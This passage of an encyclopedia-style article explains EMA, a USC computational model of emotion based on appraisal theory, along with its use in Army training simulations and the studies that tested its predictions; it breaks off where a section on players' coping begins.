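# EMA, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' computational model of emotion

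## Appraisal theory and the Army training project behind EMA

EMA, short for Emotion and Adaptation, is a computer model of human emotion. The program takes a description of what a simulated character believes and wants, and calculates which emotions the character should show, how strong they should be, and what the character should do about them. Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella, computer scientists at the University of Southern California (USC), built it in the early 2000s with US Army funding to run the characters in a training simulation. EMA belongs to affective computing, the study of systems that recognise, simulate or influence emotion. Words such as "fear" and "guilt" are labels for values inside the program, and the model doesn't require a character to feel anything.

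### How appraisal theory explains an emotion

Appraisal theory, the family of psychological theories behind EMA, holds that an emotion arises from a person's judgement, or appraisal, of what an event means for his or her own goals. If a touchdown in the last few seconds decides a football game, one of two friends watching it may be delighted and the other furious because they wanted different teams to win. Gratch (2000), in *Modeling the Interplay Between Emotion and Decision-Making*, used rival football fans to make this point and, for a military audience, added two soldiers on opposite sides who watch the same helicopter go down.

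In an appraisal, a person judges an event on several appraisal variables, including whether it is desirable, how likely it was, who caused it, whether that person deserves blame, and whether anyone can still change the outcome. For the losing fan, the touchdown is undesirable, unexpected and beyond changing, so he feels distress. If he also thinks the referee missed a foul, he has someone to blame, and his distress becomes anger. In *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, Gratch and Marsella (2004) list a dozen of these variables from the psychological literature, among them urgency (whether waiting will make matters worse) and ego involvement (how much the event affects the person's sense of self). They add that appraisal theorists agree in the abstract but differ a good deal on the details.

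The psychologists Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus described appraisal in 1990 as one step in a cycle. Suppose a driver causes an accident. He interprets what has happened and how it affects things he cares about. Appraisal sums up that interpretation (someone is hurt, and it is my fault), and he feels guilty. Coping is whatever he then does about the situation he has appraised. He might try to make up for the harm, which is problem-focused coping because it acts on the world. Or he might persuade himself that the other driver was to blame, which is emotion-focused coping because it changes only his interpretation. Either response gives him something new to appraise. If he has shifted the blame, he now appraises the accident as the other driver's fault, and his guilt gives way to anger.

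Which kind of coping people choose seems to depend on how they appraise the situation. Studies that Gratch and Marsella cite suggest that people make plans when a bad situation looks controllable and tend towards escapism or resignation when it doesn't. Emotion-focused coping takes many forms, including denial, looking for a silver lining, prayer, daydreaming and drinking. Some researchers treat suppression, or trying not to think about the matter at all, as a separate category. Problem-focused and emotion-focused coping can also be hard to tell apart, because someone who resolves to fix a problem may feel better at once and never fix it.

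Appraisal theory is not settled psychology, since researchers have no agreed definition of emotion and some theories reverse the order of events. In the James-Lange theory, changes in the body come first and affect the mind afterwards. Gratch and Marsella had a practical reason to prefer appraisal theory. It describes emotion in terms of beliefs, goals and expectations, all of which AI researchers already had ways to represent. They acknowledged that their model largely leaves out the body and suits researchers interested in deliberate reasoning better than those interested in reflexes.

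The psychologist Robert Zajonc objected in 1980 that emotional reactions are often very fast and seemingly automatic, which is hard to explain if they rest on interpretation. Several appraisal theorists responded by adding faster kinds of appraisal, according to Marsella and Gratch's *EMA* (2009). Smith and Leslie Kirby proposed two parallel processes, one drawing on associations in memory and the other on slower reasoning. Klaus Scherer proposed three levels: innate, learned and deliberate. The EMA model has a single, fast kind of appraisal, and any slowness comes from the reasoning that supplies its input. Lazarus also held that appraisal need not be deliberate and could be a reflexive assessment of whatever a person believes at that moment. This greatly weakens the objection, but it means that a theory of appraisal needs a separate account of where those beliefs come from and how quickly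 they form.

### Why the Army wanted characters with emotions

The Institute for Creative Technologies, the USC laboratory where Gratch worked on EMA, opened in 1999 on a multi-year Army contract. The Army wanted to know what would happen if specialists in artificial intelligence, graphics and immersion worked alongside people from Hollywood and the game industry, according to the institute's announcement of its latest contract (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2024). That contract is worth $181.3 million over five years, and a five-year option could bring the total to $362.6 million.

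The institute is still an Army laboratory in 2026. *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans* (Bathurst, 2026) describes it as a US Army University Affiliated Research Center, a university laboratory with a standing arrangement to do research for the Department of Defense. It joined USC's Viterbi School of Engineering in January 2023 and now also belongs to the USC Stevens School of Computing and AI. The university celebrated that school's naming in October 2026, after a $200 million gift that *Moving at the Speed of Light* (Cohen, 2026) calls one of the largest in the university's history.

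When the institute was founded, military simulations modelled physics well but human behaviour poorly. A National Research Council panel had made this point in 1998, and Gratch had run into the problem himself while modelling Apache helicopter battalions in ModSAF, a simulation that represented every unit on the battlefield individually. Apaches cross enemy lines under suppressive fire, which is meant to frighten and disorganise the troops below long enough for the helicopters to get past, even if it does not destroy them.

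The simulated troops in ModSAF had no fear. Under fire, they switched to a defensive mode and became better at shooting down helicopters than if nobody had fired at them. Gratch and Marsella (2003) recall in *Fight the Way You Train* that the developers got more realistic results only by dropping suppressive fire from the helicopters' tactics. An observer who didn't know this could have concluded that suppressive fire is useless, that Apaches needn't coordinate with artillery, and that artillery units need fewer supplies. Educators call it negative training when people perform worse after training than they would have without it. The ModSAF example shows how this could happen, but it includes no measurements of trainees who drew the wrong conclusions.

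Gratch argued against patching individual defects like this one, for example by programming troops to shoot badly under fire. Psychologists had found regularities in what provokes emotion and how it affects behaviour, and a program that captured those regularities would not need a new fix for each situation.

The argument is much stronger for conversations than for artillery. By the early 2000s the Army was preparing soldiers for peacekeeping, where a traffic accident with a civilian car can ruin an operation. The institute was building the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a simulation in which a trainee lieutenant faces such an accident and talks to the characters on the scene. In *Modeling the influence of emotion on belief for virtual training simulations*, Marsella and Gratch (2002) imagine the lieutenant asking the platoon sergeant what happened. In one version the sergeant lowers his head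 and says that his men hit the car. In another he glares at the injured child's mother and says that the civilians rammed them. A young officer has to learn to tell whether the second answer is true or the sergeant is guilty and shifting the blame.

A scriptwriter can write both answers, but no one can script the sergeant's reaction to every choice the trainee might make. The trainee is free to ask other questions, give other orders, and help the child or abandon him, and each reaction has to be believable and consistent with everything that came before. The simulation therefore needed a general procedure for working out an emotion from whatever situation the trainee had created.

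### The two programs that became EMA

Earlier emotion programs lacked such a procedure. Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner (1992), a software version of a 1988 theory of emotion by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, needed hand-written rules to decide what each event meant for a character's goals. One rule applied only to touchdowns in the closing moments of a Northwestern game.

Émile, the system that Gratch presented in 2000 and named after Rousseau's treatise on education, replaced most of these rules with a planner. A planner is a general-purpose program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal, using descriptions of what each action requires and what it changes. In Gratch's example, Jack wants to make money by playing the lottery, so he plans to drive to the store and buy a ticket. Driving puts Jack at the store, where he has to be to play. The planner records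 that link and protects it, so nothing may take Jack away from the store before he has his ticket.

Émile derived emotions from the state of these links. If some action in the plan would achieve a goal, and no other action could undo the result before it was needed, the program marked Jack's prospects as desirable. Otherwise, it marked them as undesirable. It separately recorded whether the expectation had come true yet, because hope and fear concern things that have not happened.

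To extend the example, suppose Jack's neighbour is about to take the car. Émile has no rule about neighbours or cars, so it would detect only that one person's action removes something another person's plan requires. It would then mark the prospect as undesirable and unconfirmed, which amounts to fear. It would also mark the neighbour's action as blameworthy, because its one social standard is a ban on introducing threats into other people's plans. Gratch called this standard too simple because it ignores whether the person meant any harm.

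About thirty general rules of this kind produced the characters' emotions. The strength of an emotion depended on how probable the event was and how much the affected goal mattered. The rules applied to plans, and events mattered only through their effect on those plans, so a character's emotions could change while nothing happened around it. For example, hope could turn to fear if the planner found a flaw in a promising plan.

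Someone still had to list the possible actions, their effects and each character's goals by hand. But a character that makes plans needs that list anyway, so adding emotions with Émile took little extra work. The approach was also useful scientifically. Marsella, Gratch and Petta observe in *Computational Models of Emotion* that appraisal theorists treat blame as a central variable but seldom specify how a person arrives at it, which anyone writing a program has to do.

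Marsella came to the subject from drama. With W. Lewis Johnson and Catherine LaBore, Marsella built *Carmen's Bright IDEAS*, an interactive animated story that teaches a problem-solving method to mothers of children with cancer. Carmen, who has a nine-year-old son with leukaemia and a five-year-old daughter, discusses her problems with a counsellor named Gina. Marsella, Johnson and LaBore (2000) broke scripted dialogue into pieces for software agents with emotion models to perform. The learner steers the story by controlling a character's intentions, and an automated director looks for opportunities to make it instructive. According to the USC Information Sciences Institute, where Marsella worked, mothers who tried it in clinical trials at US cancer centres found the story believable and felt it helped them remember the method. These opinions concern the whole drama, so they provide little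 evidence about the emotion model itself.

The important part of this work for EMA was how it showed stress in a character's body. Marsella drew on Lazarus's two kinds of coping to give each character a "physical focus", a mode that governed its gestures and gaze. High levels of guilt or sadness moved a character towards body focus, in which it looked away, spoke haltingly, and stroked or squeezed its own forearm. Hope or anger moved it back towards the conversation, with a full range of gestures. The mode also affected which outside events a character responded to, and a withdrawn character missed some of them.

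Émile calculated a character's emotions but did not explicitly address how they should alter its behaviour or how an onlooker would recognise them. Marsella's work supplied much of that. Gratch and Marsella combined the two systems in *Tears and Fears* (2001). Émile's rules produced the emotions, the program added up those of the same type, and the totals selected the physical focus.

The characters still could not change their feelings by rethinking a situation. Most emotion models of the time used emotion to choose actions in the world, which covers only problem-focused coping. In their 2002 paper on the sergeant, Marsella and Gratch offered a preliminary model of emotion-focused coping. They treated coping as the reverse of appraisal. The program traces an emotion back to the beliefs, goals and plans that produced it, and then changes one of them. Marsella and Gratch (2003) developed this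 into a detailed model of coping, independent of any one scenario, in *Modeling Coping Behavior in Virtual Humans*. By their 2004 article they had a program that ran Smith and Lazarus's full cycle, with what they believed was the first computational account of coping. They called it EMA in honour of Lazarus, whose 1991 book *Emotion and Adaptation* had combined appraisal and coping in a single theory.

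## How EMA turns beliefs and goals into emotion and coping

EMA cycles through appraisal and coping in five steps. It builds a picture of the situation, appraises everything in the picture that matters to the character, and labels each appraisal with an emotion. It then combines the emotions into a mood and chooses a way of coping. Coping changes the picture, and the cycle starts again.

In their 2004 article, Gratch and Marsella illustrate these steps with a simulated cancer doctor, Dr. Tom. His patient Jimmy is eleven, has inoperable cancer and is in severe pain. A human user plays Jimmy's mother, who asks the doctor to relieve the pain.

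### The causal interpretation

EMA represents the situation as a causal interpretation, a record of what the character believes about past events, the present and possible futures. It contains statements that may be true or false, such as "Jimmy's suffering has ended", and actions that would change whether they are true. As in Émile, each action has preconditions and effects. Dr. Tom can give morphine only if Jimmy's mother approves, and he believes that it would end Jimmy's suffering but hasten his death. Gratch and Marsella note that some studies contradict the idea that morphine hastens death, but EMA uses what the doctor believes.

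Each statement can have a utility, a number from −100 to 100 for how much a character wants or dislikes it. Dr. Tom gives a hastened death −100, and he thinks Jimmy would give it only −20. Statements about the future also have probabilities, which change as the character plans. Dr. Tom is 95% sure at first that he can relieve the pain, but only 80% sure after he does some planning and finds no option but morphine.

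Gratch and Marsella, in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (2004), give the arithmetic. The chance that a planned action will have a certain effect is the chance that the action works, multiplied by the chance that someone intends it and by the chance of each precondition. If another action threatens the plan, the probability of reaching the goal becomes:

P(goal) = P(plan) × [1 − P(threat)] + P(repair) × P(threat)

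A plan with a 90% chance of success, a 40% chance of disruption and a 25% chance of repair would therefore reach its goal 64% of the time. Multiplying the chances assumes that they are independent, which Gratch and Marsella accept as a first approximation.

Dr. Tom doesn't value the mother's approval in itself, but it has a utility of −50 because it leads to outcomes he cares about. EMA calculates this kind of utility from how much more likely each outcome would be if the step were certain. Suppose a goal with a utility of 80 requires a permit and is 90% likely once the permit arrives. If the permit has a 50% chance of arriving, securing it has a utility of 80 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5), or 36. If it has a 95% chance, the utility is only 3.6. A character therefore reacts much more strongly to the unlikely steps in its plan than to the likely ones.

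EMA represents intentions separately from desires. Dr. Tom has agreed to relieve Jimmy's pain, so he intends to give morphine and to get the mother's approval for it, but he would prefer that she refuse. He therefore hopes his own plan will fail, which can lead him to argue against morphine when he talks to her.

### Appraisal frames and emotions

EMA keeps an appraisal frame for each statement in the causal interpretation. The frame is a set of values that change whenever the interpretation does. The 2009 version has eight appraisal variables.

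| Appraisal variable | How EMA computes it |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the statement has utility for any character, or affects something that does. The 2004 version ignored utilities between −1 and 1. |
| Perspective | Whose point of view the frame takes. EMA can appraise one event for the character and again for other people the character knows about. |
| Desirability | The statement's utility, whether it has value in itself or derives it from what it leads to. |
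| Likelihood | For the future, the probability from the plan. For the past and present, 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. |
| Expectedness | Low if no action the character knows about could have caused the change, and otherwise high. |
| Causal attribution | Who carried out the action, sometimes with allowance for intention, foresight and coercion. |
| Controllability | Whether the character has an action available that could bring about or block the outcome. In 2004 the value was the likelihood of the most promising such action. |
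| Changeability | Whether someone or something else could reverse the outcome. |

Some of these definitions are narrower than the everyday ideas behind them. EMA treats the past as certain, so a character cannot hope that a friend escaped yesterday's disaster. A character who expected to lose the lottery also would not be surprised to win, because expectedness is low only when nothing the character knew about could have produced the event.

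The program then compares each frame with a short list of patterns. These are the seven that Marsella and Gratch give in 2009:

| Appraisal pattern | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Low expectedness | Surprise |
| Desirable, likelihood below 1 | Hope |
| Desirable, likelihood 1 | Joy |
| Undesirable, likelihood below 1 | Fear |
| Undesirable, likelihood 1 | Sadness |
| Undesirable, someone else responsible, controllability not low | Anger |
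| Undesirable for someone else, oneself responsible | Guilt |

The 2004 list followed the theory of Ortony, Clore and Collins and did not make control a condition for anger. Marsella and Gratch added that condition after comparing the model with people's answers to a questionnaire. A frame can match more than one pattern, so unexpected good news produces both surprise and joy.

Under the 2004 rule, the strength of an emotion is the outcome's desirability multiplied by its likelihood. An outcome worth 40 with a 50% chance produces hope of 20, and if the chance rises to 80%, hope rises to 32. Fear is calculated the same way, with the minus sign dropped. A hastened death is worth −100 to Dr. Tom and becomes 90% likely once Jimmy's mother approves the morphine, so his fear is 90. The approval itself is now certain and worth −50 to him, so his distress (the 2004 name for sadness) is 50. He is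 also angry with the mother because she is responsible for the approval.

EMA appraises the good and bad outcomes of an action separately, whereas standard decision theory combines them into a single expected utility. If an action has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 80 and a 90% chance of another worth −80, its expected utility is zero, the same as that of an action with no consequences. EMA instead produces hope of 72 and fear of 72, and the character may show either, depending on which outcome comes up in conversation. Gratch and Marsella point out that this lets EMA imitate framing effects, in which people judge the same choice differently depending on how it is described.

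### Mood and focus

A character may have many frames at once, so EMA has to choose which one to act on. It first adds up the intensities for each type of emotion, such as hope or fear. An S-shaped function converts each total into a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers make up the character's mood. Mood isn't about anything in particular, and it changes slowly because it depends on the whole causal interpretation.

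EMA then adds the mood back to the individual frames, so a hope of intensity X counts as X plus the amount of hope in the mood. If an event gives equal grounds for hope and fear, a character in a fearful mood will focus on the fear. Intensities on the 2004 scale go up to 100 and mood only goes up to 1, so unless the program rescales the intensities first, mood can do little more than break such ties.

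Only frames relevant to the character's current thinking can come into focus. EMA runs on Soar, a general architecture for modelling human thought, which breaks thinking into small operations such as updating a belief, revising a plan or interpreting a sentence. Each operation activates the frames attached to the information it uses. The most intense active frame, after the mood adjustment, determines the character's expression and how it copes next. If someone asks Dr. Tom what he is going to do for his patient, the program has to look up Jimmy and the morphine to understand the question, which brings his feelings about them into focus.

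This mechanism also offers a simple account of distraction. When a student goes to a party and stops thinking about a term paper, the worry about it drops out of focus, even though nothing about the paper has changed.

EMA also uses mood as a proxy for the body, which the model otherwise leaves out. Marsella and Gratch suppose that an appraisal prepares the brain and body for certain responses, and that this preparation affects later appraisals.

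### How a character copes

A character copes by changing something that gave rise to the frame in focus. The 2009 version groups twelve strategies by what they change rather than as problem-focused or emotion-focused, and the character chooses among them mostly based on controllability. *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion*, a later overview by Marsella and Gratch, illustrates many of them with a student facing an exam or a deadline.

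Two strategies change what the character attends to. It seeks information when control is high and something is uncertain or has changed unexpectedly. It suppresses information when the facts are clear or control is low, like a student who avoids checking a due date.

A character may also change its beliefs, and EMA gives this priority when the character has little control. The character can shift responsibility, as when a student blames the teacher for a bad mark, but only to someone causally connected to the event. In wishful thinking, it lowers its estimated probability of a bad outcome or raises that of a good one.

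Low control also favours changing desires. In distancing, the character lowers the utility of a goal under threat, so the student decides that the exam doesn't matter. In positive reinterpretation, the character raises the utility of a good side effect. Dr. Tom might come to care more about ending Jimmy's suffering, which could persuade him to give a drug he had been reluctant to use.

The other six strategies change intentions:

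- Planning, asking someone else to act, and making amends all need medium or high control.
- Procrastination suits a situation that the character can do little about but that may change by itself.
- Resignation means dropping an intention when there is little control. The character may still want the outcome.
- Avoidance is a reflex such as freezing or running from an uncontrollable threat. Whoever writes the scenario has to specify which actions avoid which threats.

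When several coping strategies fit the same situation, EMA evaluates them all at once but adopts them one at a time. It gives priority to acting, planning or seeking information if control is high, and to waiting if the situation is likely to change. If control is low and change is unlikely, it gives priority to changing beliefs and desires, or to resignation.

Dr. Tom copes with the approval through denial, a form of wishful thinking. He tells himself that morphine doesn't always hasten death and that Jimmy may be lucky. If this lowered his estimate of the risk from 90% to 80%, his fear would fall from 90 to 80. Gratch and Marsella limit such changes to small steps and reverse them if events contradict the new belief. But *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* concedes that EMA ignores the effects on related beliefs. Dr. Tom could persuade himself that morphine is safe for Jimmy while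 still thinking it dangerous for another patient in the same condition.

### The bird in the rehearsal room

The longest worked example in the 2009 article began by accident, when a pigeon flew in through the window while Marsella and Gratch were filming two actors for a study of gesture. The actor playing a sergeant was holding an umbrella. Within 2.6 seconds she raised her eyebrows, lowered them as her jaw dropped, backed away with the umbrella up, covered her mouth, then moved towards the bird, apparently smiling. By then it was stuck in the other actor's hair. The bird got out unharmed, but according to *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* the actors were too worked up to go on rehearsing.

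Marsella and Gratch interpret the actor's behaviour as surprise, then fear, then aggression, and finally concern for the bird. To reproduce the sequence, they hand-wrote a small model of the scene with eight statements and seven actions. In it, she strongly dislikes being injured and would also prefer the bird to be unharmed.

At the start (t0), her only goal is to take part in the role play. At t1 she hears a sound that no action she knows of could have caused, so expectedness is low and she is surprised. She copes by seeking information, turning towards the sound at t2. 200 milliseconds later (t3), she sees the bird coming, which surprises her again.

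At t4 she infers that the bird may attack. Injury is undesirable and uncertain, which matches the pattern for fear. She could hit the bird with the umbrella, but it is too close for a proper swing, so her control is low. EMA gives priority to avoidance when a threat is uncontrollable, so at t5 she starts to run.

By t6, 300 milliseconds later, she has enough room to swing. Marsella and Gratch write that this makes the bird's attack more viable, but they evidently mean her own strike, since hers is the one that needs room. Her control rises, and they report that she now feels anger rather than fear.

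Their table doesn't quite produce this result. Injury is still undesirable and uncertain, and the pattern for fear has no condition about control, so fear and anger both apply. The 2004 intensity rule gives both the same intensity because it multiplies the same two numbers for each. This affects her face more than her actions, because EMA uses the labels mainly to select expressions and chooses coping strategies from the appraisal values themselves. The rise in control is therefore enough to make her stop fleeing and start planning.

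At t7 she plans to raise the umbrella and strike, which would stop the bird's approach and so remove a precondition of its attack. She now has some hope. She begins to raise the umbrella at t8, but at t9 she sees the bird stuck in the other actor's hair. It is no longer approaching, so the probability of an attack falls to zero and the threat to her disappears. Only the injury to the bird remains. She knows a way to help it and does so instead of finishing her plan.

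EMA labels this last emotion anger, although in the video she looks concerned. Sadness also fits the table, because the injury is undesirable and certain. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge the mismatch and propose adding rules for emotions felt on someone else's behalf. These rules might block sympathy for anything that is still a threat, so her concern would begin when the bird stopped being dangerous.

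The model roughly reproduces the video, but this is weak evidence for the theory behind it. Marsella and Gratch chose the statements, actions and preferences themselves, and they took the 200-millisecond delay from the video. They also wrote a special rule to supply the thought that the bird might attack, because EMA had no general way to recognise intentions. They present the bird example as an illustration rather than a test, and they describe the delays as free parameters that give them "considerable latitude" in fitting the model to data.

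### One level of appraisal or several

Marsella and Gratch wanted to illustrate a claim about speed. The actor's eyebrows went up within about 60 milliseconds, the kind of reaction that Zajonc thought was too fast to depend on interpretation. Her concern for the bird took a second or more, and a theory of appraisal has to explain both reactions.

Scherer's theory uses a fixed sequence of checks. A person first judges whether an event is relevant, then what it implies, then whether they can cope with it, and finally how it fits with personal and social standards. Scherer argues that it would be wasteful to analyse an irrelevant event in depth, and that people can't judge whether they can cope before they know what they have to cope with. The checks correspond well to the actor's surprise, fear, aggression and concern. Smith and Kirby's two processes can also explain the video. The actor's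 surprise could come from memory, her concern from reasoning, and her fear and anger from both.

In EMA, all appraisal checks run automatically and in parallel on the entire causal interpretation. Emotions occur in sequence because the information arrives in sequence. The actor becomes afraid only after she has seen the bird and inferred an attack, and her control rises only after she has moved away. Marsella and Gratch agree with Scherer that appraisals usually occur in a certain order, but deny that this order is necessary. If the actor had stood further back with the umbrella already raised, EMA would have appraised the threat as controllable as soon as she recognised it.

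They argue that this is a simpler design, and it does let one set of rules cover very different cases. The same pattern for anger applies to a bird and to a colleague's behaviour that someone finds infuriating only days later, after working out the reason for it. But EMA still needs both fast and slow processes, which it places in perception and reasoning, before appraisal. *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* describes appraisal more as "an output requirement on cognition and perception" than as a process. On that definition, the dispute is partly about where appraisal starts. In a 2004 footnote, Gratch and Marsella allowed that human appraisals may come from several processes, some of them fast and perceptual.

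All three theories can account for the video, so it cannot be used to decide between them. Marsella and Gratch concede that any theory with several interacting processes, EMA included, is hard to refute, because a theorist can adjust how the processes interact to match the timing of a particular episode. They suggest tying EMA's delays to known human reaction times. They also call for experiments, perhaps using video games, that separately vary outside events, the person's actions and the person's inferences.

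## EMA in virtual humans and the tests of its predictions

Gratch and Marsella used EMA to run the characters in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, an Army simulation of a traffic accident. *Toward Virtual Humans* (Swartout, Gratch and colleagues, 2006) describes the scene. The trainee plays a lieutenant in a small Bosnian town, on his way to meet his soldiers and help quell a civil disturbance. At the meeting point he finds that one of his platoon's Humvees has collided with a civilian car. A boy lies badly injured near his frantic mother, a crowd is forming, and a television crew starts filming. The lieutenant must decide whether to stop and help or carry on with his mission. He can talk to the platoon sergeant, a medic and the mother, who appear life-sized on a screen thirty feet wide.

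If the lieutenant asks what happened, according to Gratch and Marsella, the sergeant takes the question to be about the event with the strongest emotion attached to it, which is the accident. A program that always assumed people were asking about the latest event would answer "You arrived, sir," because the lieutenant's arrival is the most recent event. The accident is undesirable, and the sergeant's own men may be to blame. If he copes by shifting the blame, EMA changes his belief about who was responsible, and the next appraisal makes him angry with the other driver. His face shows the anger, he shakes his head and waves a hand dismissively towards her, and he says "she rammed into us" rather than "there was an accident".

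Emotion affects his actions too. If several plans would achieve a goal, he prefers the one with the most positive and least negative emotion attached. If he copes by forming a plan that requires talking to someone, he starts the conversation himself. Gratch and Marsella concede that ordinary decision theory could also choose between plans, but they prefer EMA because it can guide planning, speech and gesture with one mechanism.

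Trainees saw emotion in the characters even where there was none. Slow speech software sometimes caused long pauses before a character answered. Trainees took the pauses for emotional turmoil and wondered what the character was hiding.

### Negotiating with a doctor

The institute's next trainer was SASO-ST (Stability and Support Operations–Simulation and Training). The Natural Language Dialogue group's *SASO-ST* page lists it as active from 2004 to 2007. The trainee plays a captain who must persuade a doctor named Perez to move his clinic out of the way of a planned military operation, without threatening him or revealing the plan.

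Core, Traum and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Negotiation Skills through Practice and Reflection with Virtual Humans*, explain how EMA appraises the negotiation itself. The program adds up the strongly undesirable effects of moving the clinic to get a cost, and the strongly desirable ones to get a benefit. It also assumes that the longer the captain persists, the more likely he is to succeed. The doctor's emotion, tactics and posture all follow from this appraisal:

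| Doctor's appraisal | Emotion | Tactic | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving would do more harm than good, but the captain will probably fail | Mild fear | Changes the subject | Arms crossed |
| Moving would do more harm than good, and the captain won't let it go | Anger | Attacks the proposal | Hands on hips |
| Moving now has enough benefits to be worth discussing | Hope | Bargains | Arms relaxed at his sides |

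In one sample conversation, the doctor objects that the new site has no supplies, which he needs to treat his patients. The captain promises to provide them. If the doctor believes him, the objection disappears and the benefits of moving rise. The doctor becomes hopeful, relaxes his posture, and says they may be able to agree if the captain first brings antibiotics and plasma.

Whether the doctor believes the promise depends on trust, which EMA did not originally include. The doctor trusts the captain more if the captain is polite, shares the doctor's goals and says things that fit what the doctor already believes. In *Virtual Humans for non-team interaction training*, Traum, Swartout and colleagues describe a captain who skips the pleasantries and answers yes when the doctor asks whether he is going to attack. This honest answer gives away the operation and loses him the doctor's trust,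 and the doctor ends the conversation. Afterwards, the trainee can rewind to any point and ask the doctor questions from a list of 110, including why the negotiation failed.

No study appears to have measured whether EMA improved training. Fifteen cadets tried the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, and most of them rated the characters' behaviour as quite natural. Traum and colleagues mention trials of SASO-ST in which a hidden person stood in for part of the software. The participants were captains who had been through similar negotiations. The researchers report "strong potential" but give no figures. Neither set of results shows that anyone became a better officer or would have learned less from characters without EMA.

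### The stress questionnaire

Ratings like the cadets' are also weak evidence of whether EMA's psychology is right. Gratch and Marsella note in *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* that researchers have no agreed definition of "believable". People had found the cartoon animation in one of the two researchers' own health programs highly believable, although its designers had deliberately made it unrealistic.

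EMA's developers compared the values inside the model with people's answers to questions about emotion. They ran this test and the later ones themselves, sometimes with colleagues, so they also chose the tests and translated each situation into terms that EMA could process.

The first test, in 2004, used the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, a clinical instrument that asks people to imagine a stressful episode in three stages. In one episode, they urgently need a document that proves their professional qualifications and can't find it. A few days later, it is still missing. In the end, they have to prove their qualifications in a less satisfactory way. At each stage, they report what they would feel, how they see the situation and what they would do.

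The episodes follow two plots, each with a good or a bad ending. In one plot, something bad has already happened but may be reversible. Gratch and Marsella represented this as a friend moving away and the chance to join a club. The probability of repairing the damage fell from 66% to 33%, then became either 100% or 0%. In the other plot, someone else may soon cause a loss. The probability of the loss rose from 50% to 75%, and then it either happened or didn't. The goal at stake always had a utility of 100.

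The questionnaire's developers had identified typical patterns in the answers of healthy adults, and Gratch and Marsella checked EMA against nine of these patterns. It matched seven fully and two in part. In the story of the departed friend, for example, EMA at first proposed joining a club and watching for news. When the chance of success fell, it proposed avoiding news and caring less about the friendship. As people lose control of a problem, they also tend to do less about it and more about their feelings.

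Several of these matches were almost guaranteed, because EMA already chose coping strategies mainly by how much control the character had. Gratch and Marsella also gave the character something useful to do in the first plot and nothing in the second, so it was bound to have more control in the first. The test did show that the rules work together sensibly as a situation changes. But it left out an important part of the theory, because the coping strategies EMA proposed at one stage did not affect the next.

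One of the two partial matches concerned control. People feel they are losing control as a loss approaches, but EMA gave the character no control from the beginning because Gratch and Marsella had not included any action that could prevent the loss. They note that adding one would relax this assumption. Their freedom to choose actions and probabilities could also have helped the model elsewhere.

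The failure on sadness was more serious. People feel sadder about a looming loss than about a setback they may be able to reverse, but EMA predicted the opposite. Its rule for sadness requires the bad outcome to be certain. In the story about the reversible setback, the friend had already gone, so EMA produced sadness at once, while the looming loss produced only fear until it happened. Gratch and Marsella suggested that sadness might depend on a lack of control, as many psychologists believe, and that they could easily add this to the model.

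But the condition about control in Gratch and Marsella's 2009 emotion table applies only to anger. The change may have made anger more realistic, but if they ran the same stories with that table, the model would repeat its error of predicting fear at the looming loss and no sadness until the end.

The questionnaire also describes a typical person rather than any particular one. Gratch and Marsella acknowledge that people appraise and cope in considerably different ways, and that a stricter test would use each person's own expectations and preferences.

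### A rigged game of Battleship

Imagined stress may differ from real stress, so the next experiment used a game in which people had something to win or lose. In *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009) recruited 107 people in Los Angeles to play Battleship, the board game in which two players try to sink each other's hidden ships. The opponent secretly worked for the researchers, saw the player's ships through a hidden camera, and controlled the hits and misses so that 53 people won and 54 lost.

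Players rated their emotions from 0 to 100 at the start of the game, again when one side had lost three of its four ships, and again at the end. They also rated how likely they thought they were to win and how much they wanted to. After the researchers excluded six sessions, 101 people remained.

The study compared equations for the strength of an emotion. The expected utility equation multiplies how much a player wants to win by the chance of winning (for hope and joy) or of losing (for fear and sadness). An additive equation adds the two. A threshold equation allows an emotion only when the probability passes some point, and an expectation-change equation uses the latest change in probability. EMA uses expected utility for hope and fear, and a threshold for joy and sadness because both require certainty.

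The researchers fitted each equation to the players' ratings. The table gives r², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. "Poor" means the equation did worse than using the average rating every time.

| Equation | Hope | Fear | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Additive | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Threshold | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Expectation change | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

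The results support EMA's rule for hope and fear, but not its rule for joy and sadness. However, the fitted equations somewhat resemble a threshold, especially for sadness, which grew with roughly the cube of the chance of losing. Apart from a small constant, a 50% chance of losing produced only about 12% as much sadness as certain defeat. A separate analysis of only when emotions changed significantly supported the threshold for both joy and sadness.

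The researchers attribute the mismatch to smaller goals within the game. A player who sinks a ship may be happy about the ship while still only hoping to win. If he reports both feelings as joy, his joy will seem to rise with his chance of winning, even if he feels joy only about things that are certain. EMA would produce the same pattern if its description of the game included the individual ships.

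This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they didn't ask players what they were happy about. They need this explanation to conclude that, of the systems they surveyed, only EMA and one other were consistent with the data.

The high r² values are also less impressive than they look. The researchers divided the players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, and fitted the equations to each group's average at five stages of the game. That gives at most twenty data points for each emotion, and the expected utility equation had four adjustable parameters. A good fit to these averages does not mean EMA could predict how a particular player felt.

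The experiment tested the effect of probability better than the effect of desire. The researchers told some players that they could win an extra $10 and others that they could lose $10, but this made almost no difference to the players' answers. The researchers therefore had to rely on players' own ratings of how much they wanted to win. They acknowledge that players may have tried to make a good impression or reported what they believed people feel in such situations.

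The poor result for expectation change may be specific to this kind of game. Earlier experiments with single gambles had supported the idea that surprising outcomes produce stronger emotions. In Battleship the odds shift gradually, and it isn't obvious whether players compare their current chances with those at the last move, the last sunk ship or the start of the game. The researchers used the previous questionnaire as the point of comparison.

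### How the players coped

The same games provided a test of three of EMA's coping strategies, with mixed results.

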